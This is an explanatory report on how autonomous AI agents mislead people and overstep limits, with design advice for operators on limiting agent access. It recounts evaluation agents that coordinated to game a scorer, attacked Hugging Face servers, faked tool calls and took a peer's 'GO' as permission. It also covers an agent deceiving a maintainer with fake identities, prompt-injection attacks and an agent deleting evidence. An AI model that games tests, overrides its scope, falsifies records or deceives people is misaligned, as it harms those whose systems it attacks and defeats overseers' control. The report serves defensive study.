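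*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but could redact non-public information. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

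The exchange began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message on an unsanctioned board, asking any other agents that might see it for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

The agents soon found a way to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Hundreds of them believed it did, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

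The next morning, an agent with the same task as the first but a much larger budget took over the first agent's work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as announcing a hold or inviting others to veto a plan. These rules didn't always work, and one agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto its plan before going ahead.

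On 10 July, an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next day, that agent gained access to data on a Hugging Face server, and another agent did the same and posted the method. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

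OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were using such a board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. The company later rebuilt the affected system after an outage, which erased the old board, and resumed testing on 7 July. It didn't detect the new activity until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

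The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of the faked calls were small, obvious tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but an investigator shouldn't assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

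### What the agents were trying to do

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour of the attack and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

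These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. The classification also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic came to regard as weak evidence of what its own models believed. Still, both accounts suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test, not to harm the company.

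Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their scope and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

A message from another agent could be enough to overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its task didn't authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

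### Training, incentives and coordination

Shared training could explain why so many agents behaved alike, since copies of the same model may make the same choice without communicating. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using an official collaboration tool, and believes the improvised messaging grew out of this training. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems. Some of this behaviour earned rewards. But only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, so shared training can't be the whole explanation.

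The agents also had similar incentives. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join. A shared interest in passing impossible tasks explains why agents exchanged ways to cheat, but it doesn't easily explain why some risked their own results for the others. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. Others ran experiments that could have made them fail and would produce results only after their own runs had ended.

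Strong evidence suggests that the agents coordinated deliberately once they had met. They assigned work, recruited volunteers and changed plans in response to one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. However, the first message was a request for help, and there is no sign that the agents had planned an attack beforehand. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Most seem to have joined after reading about it on the board.

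The evidence therefore suggests that the agents started to cheat because of their training and impossible tasks, and that their cheating grew into such a large attack because they coordinated. On 8 May, before any known message board existed, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through its internet restrictions. In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction probably amplified an existing tendency. Confirming this would require running the same model on the same tasks without a message board.

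In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, its production harness and system prompt reduced the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by as much as a hundredfold or more. This is encouraging for companies that use the released products with those protections, but an operator who builds a different harness can't assume the same benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, joined the attack when it ran without those protections.

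## Why people trust an agent they should question

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission, although the sender had no authority to give it. People also accept what agents tell them on weak evidence, often for sensible reasons. Most of an agent's work may be correct, and checking all of it would use up the time the agent saves. A finance director who approves an agent's quarterly report after a quick look will usually be right to do so, but a report with errors can look exactly like a correct one.

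### Three sources of misleading output

An attacker may have corrupted the agent. For example, a false entry in its memory could lead it to tell a finance director that a fraudster's bank account belongs to a supplier. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception. The attacker never has to contact the director, because the agent passes on the false information.

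An agent that nobody has tampered with can mislead a user as badly as one that has been tampered with. For example, it can read an exchange rate backwards and report the wrong revenue as confidently as it would report the right figure.

An agent may also mislead people to help it reach a goal, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they faked tool calls. Asking such an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

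She may be unable to tell these cases apart, because she sees only a well-written summary. There is little public evidence of how often each occurs at work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, for example, named no incident of misplaced trust when they launched OWASP's list. Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes a related problem called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a director who reads that revenue rose by 4% before she opens the ledger is inclined to find that figure plausible.

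Trusting an agent without checking its work is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time. Suppose 2 in 100 of an agent's reports contain an error, and a full check takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 takes nearly 17 hours and finds two errors, which is more than eight hours of work per error. That time is well spent if an error could send a large payment to a fraudster, but not if it would only misspell a heading.

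People do seem to make this calculation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Some of the users stopped paying attention without deciding to, and realised it only afterwards, typically when something went visibly wrong. One realised it after seeing a citation to an article that didn't exist. Others approved commands or told the agent to fix whatever had failed, without evaluating anything. An operator who counts a person's clicks and messages could therefore mistake this activity for oversight.

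Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Telling people to pay more attention might not help, because some of these participants were already checking the code, but with the wrong tests.

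Supervising an agent can also narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it focused people's attention on the path the agent had chosen and made them less aware of the manipulative designs overall. Similarly, a director who follows the reporting agent step by step may notice a mistake in one step but miss that the agent never opened one region's ledger.

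Over time, people may lose the skills they need to check an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt this was already happening to their own programming skills.

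### Human-like manner

People tend to treat things that resemble humans as if they were human. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews psychological research that describes this as largely involuntary. People know far more about other people than about machines, so they use what they know about people to interpret anything that behaves vaguely like a person. In experiments in the 1990s, participants knew they were dealing with computers but were polite to them anyway.

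Designers add some human-like cues on purpose, such as a name or an icon that suggests typing. Others, such as fluent language, come from training on text that people wrote. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people found voice assistants with human-like speech more intelligent and competent, and were more willing to give them additional tasks.

The risk with an agent at work is that people trust ordinary phrases such as "I have verified the supplier's details". When a colleague says this, it means that somebody looked at the details and will have to answer for a mistake, but an agent can generate the same sentence without having queried a database. A director can check the log for the query, but the familiar phrase gives her little reason to.

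The evidence that this mechanism explains bad approvals is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Much of the research that Akbulut and colleagues review concerns robots, voice assistants and chatbots, and someone who is fond of a voice assistant at home may still read a payment request carefully at work.

### Apparent expertise

A person who can't judge an answer directly has to judge it by signs of quality. With human writers, good prose and a list of references are imperfect but useful signs, because both take effort and some knowledge. A language model easily produces both, whether or not the answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy.

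Expertise only partly protects people from trusting an agent too much. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. In these cases they know enough to follow the agent's answer but not enough to notice its mistakes.

A model can also make a case at greater length and speed than any person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether this makes it more persuasive. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

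The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the policies and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Practising against the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

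The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Those limits cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the experiments, conditions with more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

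In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers also contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

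These results don't show that an agent can talk a finance director into a bad payment. The participants were chatting with a stranger about politics or charity, not supervising work they were responsible for. They also couldn't check an opinion on a policy against a ledger, as a finance director could check a revenue figure. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. And because participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI, the results can't show how much people trust a machine because it is a machine.

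The finding about accuracy seems most relevant to agents. An agent's approval request can easily contain 30 claims, and a reader who can't check them may find it more convincing than a request with five. These experiments didn't involve approving an agent's actions, so it's still a guess that shorter requests would lead to better decisions.

### Explanations that do not match the actions

When an agent explains what it did, it usually has a record of the steps in its context, so the explanation may well be accurate. But nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the record or identifies what led the agent to choose a step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on both problems, including reasoning that didn't reflect what drove an agent's actions and reports that concealed failures. Agents can also misstate what a tool returned.

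People rely on an agent's plans in a similar way. According to a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But the model writes the plan before it sees the results of its first step, and those results may lead it to do something else.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead if the agent was working from corrupted information. In one scenario that Li and colleagues built, an agent compares the prices of two ride services, but somebody has tampered with the description of one service's tool so that the agent adds $10 to the competitor's fare. The agent then recommends the ride that appears cheaper. Its reasoning is sound given those prices, so a user who reads it closely will find no mistake. Looking up the competitor's fare would expose the problem.

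An agent's explanations are a doubtful safeguard by themselves. A good explanation can save a reviewer a lot of time by showing what to check, such as which fare or which ledger. It becomes dangerous when the reviewer reads it instead of checking.

### "Is it done?" and "Is it safe?"

Most companies already train staff to recognise phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks the recipient into opening a file or giving away a password. Li and colleagues argue that this training may not transfer to agents. A phishing email arrives uninvited, which gives the recipient reason to ask whether it is safe. Someone who has given an agent a job is waiting for the result, so they ask whether the job is done rather than whether the result is safe.

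Fraud that comes through a person's own agent also lacks the warning sign of a suspicious sender. A fraudster who emails the finance director about a supplier's new bank account has to imitate the supplier, and may get the address or tone wrong. If the fraudster corrupts the agent's memory instead, the account number arrives in a report the director asked for, from an agent she uses every day.

The argument is persuasive, but Li and colleagues didn't test it directly. To do that, they would have to give similar people the same false information, some by email and others through an agent, and compare how many in each group accepted it.

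### The maintainer who refused

In AISI's July exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, who was in much the same position as someone who receives a phishing email. Maintainers decide which proposed changes a project accepts. The agent researched this project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve its malicious code. After someone challenged the submission in public, the agent considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

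The maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI, a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing damage. AISI credits human judgement and caution about AI-generated code, but warns that in several cases safety depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as backup. These details come largely from the institute. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the government didn't make the institute's staff available for comment, but GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

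Nobody had corrupted this agent, and its target wasn't its user. The maintainer had delegated nothing to it and was reviewing a stranger's work, which is when people tend to ask whether something is safe. That may have helped the maintainer refuse, though one refusal isn't enough to show that it did. A programmer might not be as suspicious if their own coding agent proposed the same change at the end of a long and otherwise successful session.

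### The HAT-Lab study

Li and colleagues measured how often people notice when their own agent is misleading them. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) with nine realistic tasks. In each task, the agent did something harmful or misleading.

| The user's task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used an odd spelling, following hidden text in a job advert |
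| Choose a job candidate | Favoured one candidate because of hidden text in a CV |
| Write a medical report | Reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged it because of a planted comment |
| Answer a research question | Stopped searching the web and invented citations |
| Find a software library | Recommended a malicious one |
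| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent out personal data, then deleted the evidence |
| Choose a ride service | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The 303 participants were mostly young, well educated and used to AI, and 119 of them worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant did three of the tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work and asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

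Each participant also saw one of three kinds of warning. The static disclaimer appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside every response. The interactive alert interrupted participants when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Participants noticed a problem in 8.6% of cases with the static disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They could describe what had gone wrong less often. The paper's headline figure for correct identification is 2.7%, but this appears to cover only the static disclaimer, and the figure with the alert was 17.2%.

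Li and colleagues describe the first set of figures as shares of participants, but they must be shares of tasks. The group in the results table had 183 people, and no whole number out of 183 rounds to 8.6%. Those people did 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. Across all three warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once, which is still poor but much better than one person in twelve.

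Only 24% of the people who received the static disclaimer remembered seeing it, so it was close to no warning. Alerts helped most when users could easily check the output. With alerts, the share of users who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the research question, but only from 7.9% to 15% for ride services and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is roughly three people. The pattern still makes sense, because users can see an odd spelling on the page but have to look up the real fare to spot a false one.

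People who miss an attack aren't always careless. The email agent deleted the evidence of what it had done, so the user may have had little to notice, and better habits don't help when people can't see the relevant facts.

### Why participants missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identified six patterns in what participants wrote. Some concentrated so hard on the task that they had no attention left for security. Some checked the first few results and trusted the rest, or overlooked a risk because the agent was so useful. Others assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe, or grew less careful after good experiences. Finally, some took a warning as a sign that the system was protecting them, which is the most awkward pattern for designers. Participants who saw a reminder or an alert but missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards.

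The paper also claims that these patterns reinforce each other in a predictable sequence that ends in complete reliance on the agent. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of comments by different people after a session of about 40 minutes. Showing a sequence would require observing the same people over time, which Li and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call for longer studies.

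Participants' confidence before the tasks had no detectable relation to whether they noticed problems. With the static disclaimer, confident participants noticed problems in 8.0% of cases and less confident ones in 8.9%. An employee's assurance that they would spot a bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence that they would. Questioning the output seemed to help. People who reported relying on their own judgement noticed problems in 19.6% of cases, compared with about 11% for everyone else. But they reported this after the task, and some may have started relying on their own judgement because they had noticed something odd.

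The paper also claims that people recognise risky tasks but don't act accordingly. Its evidence is that participants rated the medical attack the most severe but rarely noticed it. In the sample questionnaire, however, the severity question includes information about the attack, so the ratings show how serious participants thought it was once they knew about it, not what they believed while they were working.

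### How reliable the HAT-Lab figures are

The study counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing an attack. Someone who answered "unsure" after every task would have been counted as noticing every attack without identifying any. So 8.6% probably overstates how often people recognised a problem.

Every task contained an attack, so the study can't measure false alarms. A warning that made people suspicious of everything would also raise the noticing rate. The figures for correct identification suggest that the alerts did more than this, since vague suspicion wouldn't help anyone describe the attack. But in real use, alerts depend on software that recognises suspicious output, and such software will miss some attacks and interrupt some harmless work.

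The group sizes are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to the three warnings in groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce the groups in the table. If the table is right, readers can't tell how participants were assigned, and the higher rates may be due to differences between the groups rather than the warnings.

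Taken at face value, the gap between the static disclaimer shown at the start and the other two warnings is unlikely to have arisen by chance, even if each person is counted only once. The gap between the reminder (36 of 180 cases) and the alert (45 of 180) could easily be chance. An operator has some reason to prefer either one to the disclaimer, but this study isn't enough to choose between them.

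The claim that experts do worse is even weaker. With the static disclaimer, technical professionals noticed problems in 6.8% of tasks (about 14 of 207) and everyone else in 9.6% (about 33 of 342). A difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in four, even if all the tasks were independent. The professionals also scored slightly lower with the other two warnings, but these differences are just as small.

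Li and colleagues point to the software-library task, where no professional noticed the attack and 8.1% of the others did. Only about a third of each group did that task, so 8.1% is probably three people. The comparison also counts healthcare workers as non-experts, even when the task is a medical report. The paper found a larger gap by education, 4.6% for people with postgraduate degrees against 10.7% for the rest, but a postgraduate degree in an unrelated field doesn't make someone an expert in software libraries. The results suggest that technical expertise gave no visible protection. That is worrying for a company that relies on its engineers to catch bad recommendations, even if expertise didn't make people more vulnerable.

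Finally, the study measured whether people noticed a problem, but not what they decided. A participant could notice something odd and still follow the agent's advice, or miss the hidden text in the CV and choose a different candidate anyway.

### Distrust that discards correct help

A person can also trust an agent too little, which can do as much damage as trusting it too much. Suppose the reporting agent correctly warns the finance director that a supplier's bank details changed the day before a payment. If the agent raised a false alarm last week, she may dismiss the warning and pay a fraudster.

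A human-like manner may also contribute to this error. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theory published in the *Academy of Management Review*. People expect to feel betrayed if something that seems able to make its own choices lets them down, so they are wary of relying on it. A name and a voice might therefore make an agent seem more capable but also make users more reluctant to depend on it. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger, and the article reports no measurements.

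The rarer bad proposals are, the more good ones a distrustful reviewer will wrongly suspect for each bad one caught. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful, and its reviewer notices 25% of the harmful ones, the rate in HAT-Lab with the alert. The reviewer catches five. If the reviewer also wrongly suspects 10% of the 980 harmless proposals, that adds 98 good proposals to the five bad ones. This may be acceptable if suspicion leads to a two-minute check, but not if the reviewer rejects every proposal that seems suspicious.

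Over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack with a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future, and Li and colleagues recommend simulated attacks as training. That seems worth trying, but a promise made minutes after the experiment is weak evidence of a lasting change. People could also keep the promise by rejecting everything, which would make them more cautious without improving their judgement. A company that trains its staff this way should therefore mix correct outputs with the corrupted ones, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their programming tasks, and count how many of the correct ones people reject.

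## Deciding what the agent may reach and do

Participants in the HAT-Lab study missed three out of four attacks even when an alert interrupted them, so an operator shouldn't rely on people to catch every harmful action. It is safer to make many of those actions impossible before the agent starts work. An agent with no way to contact outsiders can't send them a customer list, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has misread its instructions.

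In its separate top ten for applications built on language models, OWASP uses the term excessive agency for the risk that an application can do more than its job requires. This risk rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. The announcement from OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says expert judgement and the record of incidents agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. Zenity supports the project and sells protection for agents, so he isn't neutral. The ranking doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs.

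### Least privilege and least agency

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its work requires. OWASP's agentic list adds the principle of least agency, which also limits how freely an agent can use that access. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks".

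Suppose two reporting agents can use the same email account. One sends its messages immediately, while the harness holds the other's until the finance director releases them. Both agents have the same access rights, but the second has much less agency. An operator can also reduce agency by limiting how long an agent runs or how many tool calls it makes, or by preventing it from delegating work to other agents.

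### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on agents. According to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, this was the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically about agents.

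The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and testing methods mature, it advises them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

In one invented scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

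The guidance doesn't measure how much its recommendations reduce harm. Much of it applies established security practice to agents, which is a good reason to take it seriously but not evidence that it is sufficient. Read literally, the advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out an agent that reads a company's ledger. But the agencies explain in detail how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to allow such actions. An operator could reasonably limit agents to low-risk work by default and require a written justification for anything else.

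### State the task and its scope

The operator should start by writing down what the agent is for, what it may use and what it must not do. The reporting agent's task might be to add up the quarter's revenue by region, convert the totals at published exchange rates, draw charts and give the finance director a draft. It would not be allowed to open individual customers' records, change the ledger or contact anyone else. The Five Eyes agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

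This is also the time to ask whether the job needs an agent. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. If the report follows the same steps every quarter, a fixed workflow may be enough.

A narrow task makes an agent easier to test but less adaptable. AWS recommends giving each agent a single job, because when an agent takes on more jobs, one misinterpretation can disrupt several of them. But the company then has more agents to maintain and more handovers in which errors can spread.

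### List every tool and credential

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and which agents may use it. Approving a service shouldn't mean approving everything it can do, since searching support tickets is much less risky than changing them. An update can let a read-only tool change data, so OpenAI advises blocking new functions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. These reviews take staff time and delay useful features.

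The inventory should include any credentials the agent could find, as well as those the operator gave it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

For the reporting agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Reads sensitive data? | Reads untrusted text? | Acts externally? | Can its effects be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query, read-only | Yes, including bank details | Possibly, in fields that customers fill in | No | It changes nothing |
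| Web fetcher | No | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it requests | No, if a request has carried data out |
| Code runner | Yes, in any file it can open | Possibly, in downloaded files | Yes, if it has network access | Only if backups survive |
| Email sender | No | No | Yes | No |

The web fetcher is an easily overlooked way for data to leave. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that any tool that can make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker, even if it only loads an image.

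The operator should also consider what the agent can do by combining its tools. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential thing an agent can complete before somebody or something else has to make a decision. For this agent, that could be emailing every customer's bank details to a stranger, which requires both the database tool and the email tool.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

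Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for that kind of combination. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. The reporting agent has all three, and removing any one of them would block this attack.

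Willison would rather remove a capability from an agent than rely on filtering. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. Models have since become harder to hijack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of damage. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

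- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as deleting a record. Willison welcomed this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, and a planted instruction can also make an agent destroy or alter things. If a job needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

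Meta gives examples of what a designer might give up. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details has to ask before it books anything. A research assistant that can browse freely and submit forms works in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A coding agent that changes internal systems without supervision can read only material from trusted authors.

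An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. The reporting agent could look up exchange rates first, then lose access to the web and email before it opens the ledger. A planted instruction might remain in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the ledger's data out. It also couldn't look up anything else it turned out to need.

Willison later pointed out, in a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private. For example, if an agent reads public web pages and posts to a company's social media account, an instruction planted on one of those pages could make it publish a false profit warning. An operator should therefore treat this combination as risky, although the rule permits it.

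Neither test covers failures without an attacker. Meta says that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent that reads only trusted internal files can comply with the rule and still delete a live database. It makes sense to use the rule to reject dangerous designs, but complying with it isn't enough reason to approve a design.

### Remove what the task does not need

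The reporting agent needs only revenue totals, so the operator can replace the tool that queries the whole database with one that returns only the quarter's totals by region. The agent doesn't need a web fetcher if the harness collects a fixed list of exchange rates and passes them on. It doesn't need email if it can save its draft in a folder that the finance director can open.

Agents often have much broader permissions than their task needs because somebody chose the quickest setting. AWS warns about wildcards, which grant access to every resource that matches a pattern, including resources created later. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked.

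Removing access can also stop the agent from doing some of its most useful work. Without access to individual records, for example, it can point out that a regional total looks odd, but an analyst has to find out why.

### Give the agent its own identity

Many agents work through a person's account or a shared system account. If an agent uses the finance director's login to open 4,000 customer records, the log records the access under her name. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys and listing the agent in a registry. Other systems can then refuse requests from unregistered agents, and investigators can distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose account it uses.

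A separate identity can create a problem if the agent has more power than the person instructing it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. The system that holds the logs should prevent this by checking the employee's authority as well as the agent's.

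The agent's credentials should also expire soon after it finishes. If the reporting agent runs for an hour each quarter, a thief could use a permanent password for all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas one-hour credentials that the company issues only when needed are valid for just four. A hijacked agent could still misuse them during those hours, so they also need to be narrow. OpenAI recommends issuing them for a specific task and service, and keeping longer-lived credentials out of the model's context, where the model could read them and copy them into an email.

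Systems should check permission at each request instead of relying on a decision made when the agent started. Otherwise an agent may keep using access that somebody has since withdrawn. This takes engineering work, and a long run may fail halfway through when a credential expires. In an emergency, responders also have to deal with credentials that are still valid.

### Isolate where it runs and what it can contact

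An agent that can run code may reach files or networks that its operator forgot about, even if it has the right permissions. Isolation restricts the files, programs and network addresses available to that code. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't necessarily provide isolation, which depends on where the agent runs. The reporting agent's chart script could run in a sealed-off environment, or sandbox, with the quarter's totals, a temporary folder and no network connection.

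The operator should test the agent's isolation by trying to contact a forbidden address from inside its environment. Anthropic's models attacked outsiders during tests that were supposed to be offline. Reading the agent's instructions won't reveal such a mistake if they are based on the same wrong assumption.

Isolation software can have flaws. Help Net Security reports a vulnerability in Cursor that let attackers exploit commands the tool approved automatically, and another in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent's output change the boundary of its sandbox. The settings that confine an agent should therefore be stored where the agent can't change them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend the same for its logs.

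But an isolated agent can't download a missing program or look up an unfamiliar error message. A company can install approved software in advance, but a programmer who needs an unusual library has to wait for someone to add it.

### Make destructive actions reversible or impossible

An agent that works on a copy of the data can't damage the original. The reporting agent can read a copy of the ledger that the company refreshes every night, though its report will miss corrections made that day. If an agent has to change live data, the company needs backups that the agent's credentials can't delete, unlike those at PocketOS, and it should practise restoring them.

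Agents can also propose changes without making them. OpenAI describes a coding agent that may write a fix and submit it for review, but can't add it to the product. The agent still does most of the work, and a harmful fix takes effect only if someone accepts it. But fixes have to wait for a reviewer, who may have little time for each one if the agent produces 50 a day.

Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed. A company can restore a deleted record, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's bank details, and it may not be able to recover a payment. For these actions, the operator has to either remove the agent's ability to take them or require separate approval first. OpenAI notes that even if an agent needs approval to send a message, it may already have read sensitive records, which might leak by another route. The operator therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well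 as what it sends.

### What the redesigned agent lost

After these changes, the reporting agent can still produce the report, but it has lost much of its flexibility.

| Original tool | Replacement | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Read-only regional totals from last night's copy | Investigate an odd total or include today's corrections |
| Web fetcher | A fixed list of exchange rates, as numbers | Research the market or find another source if the usual one fails |
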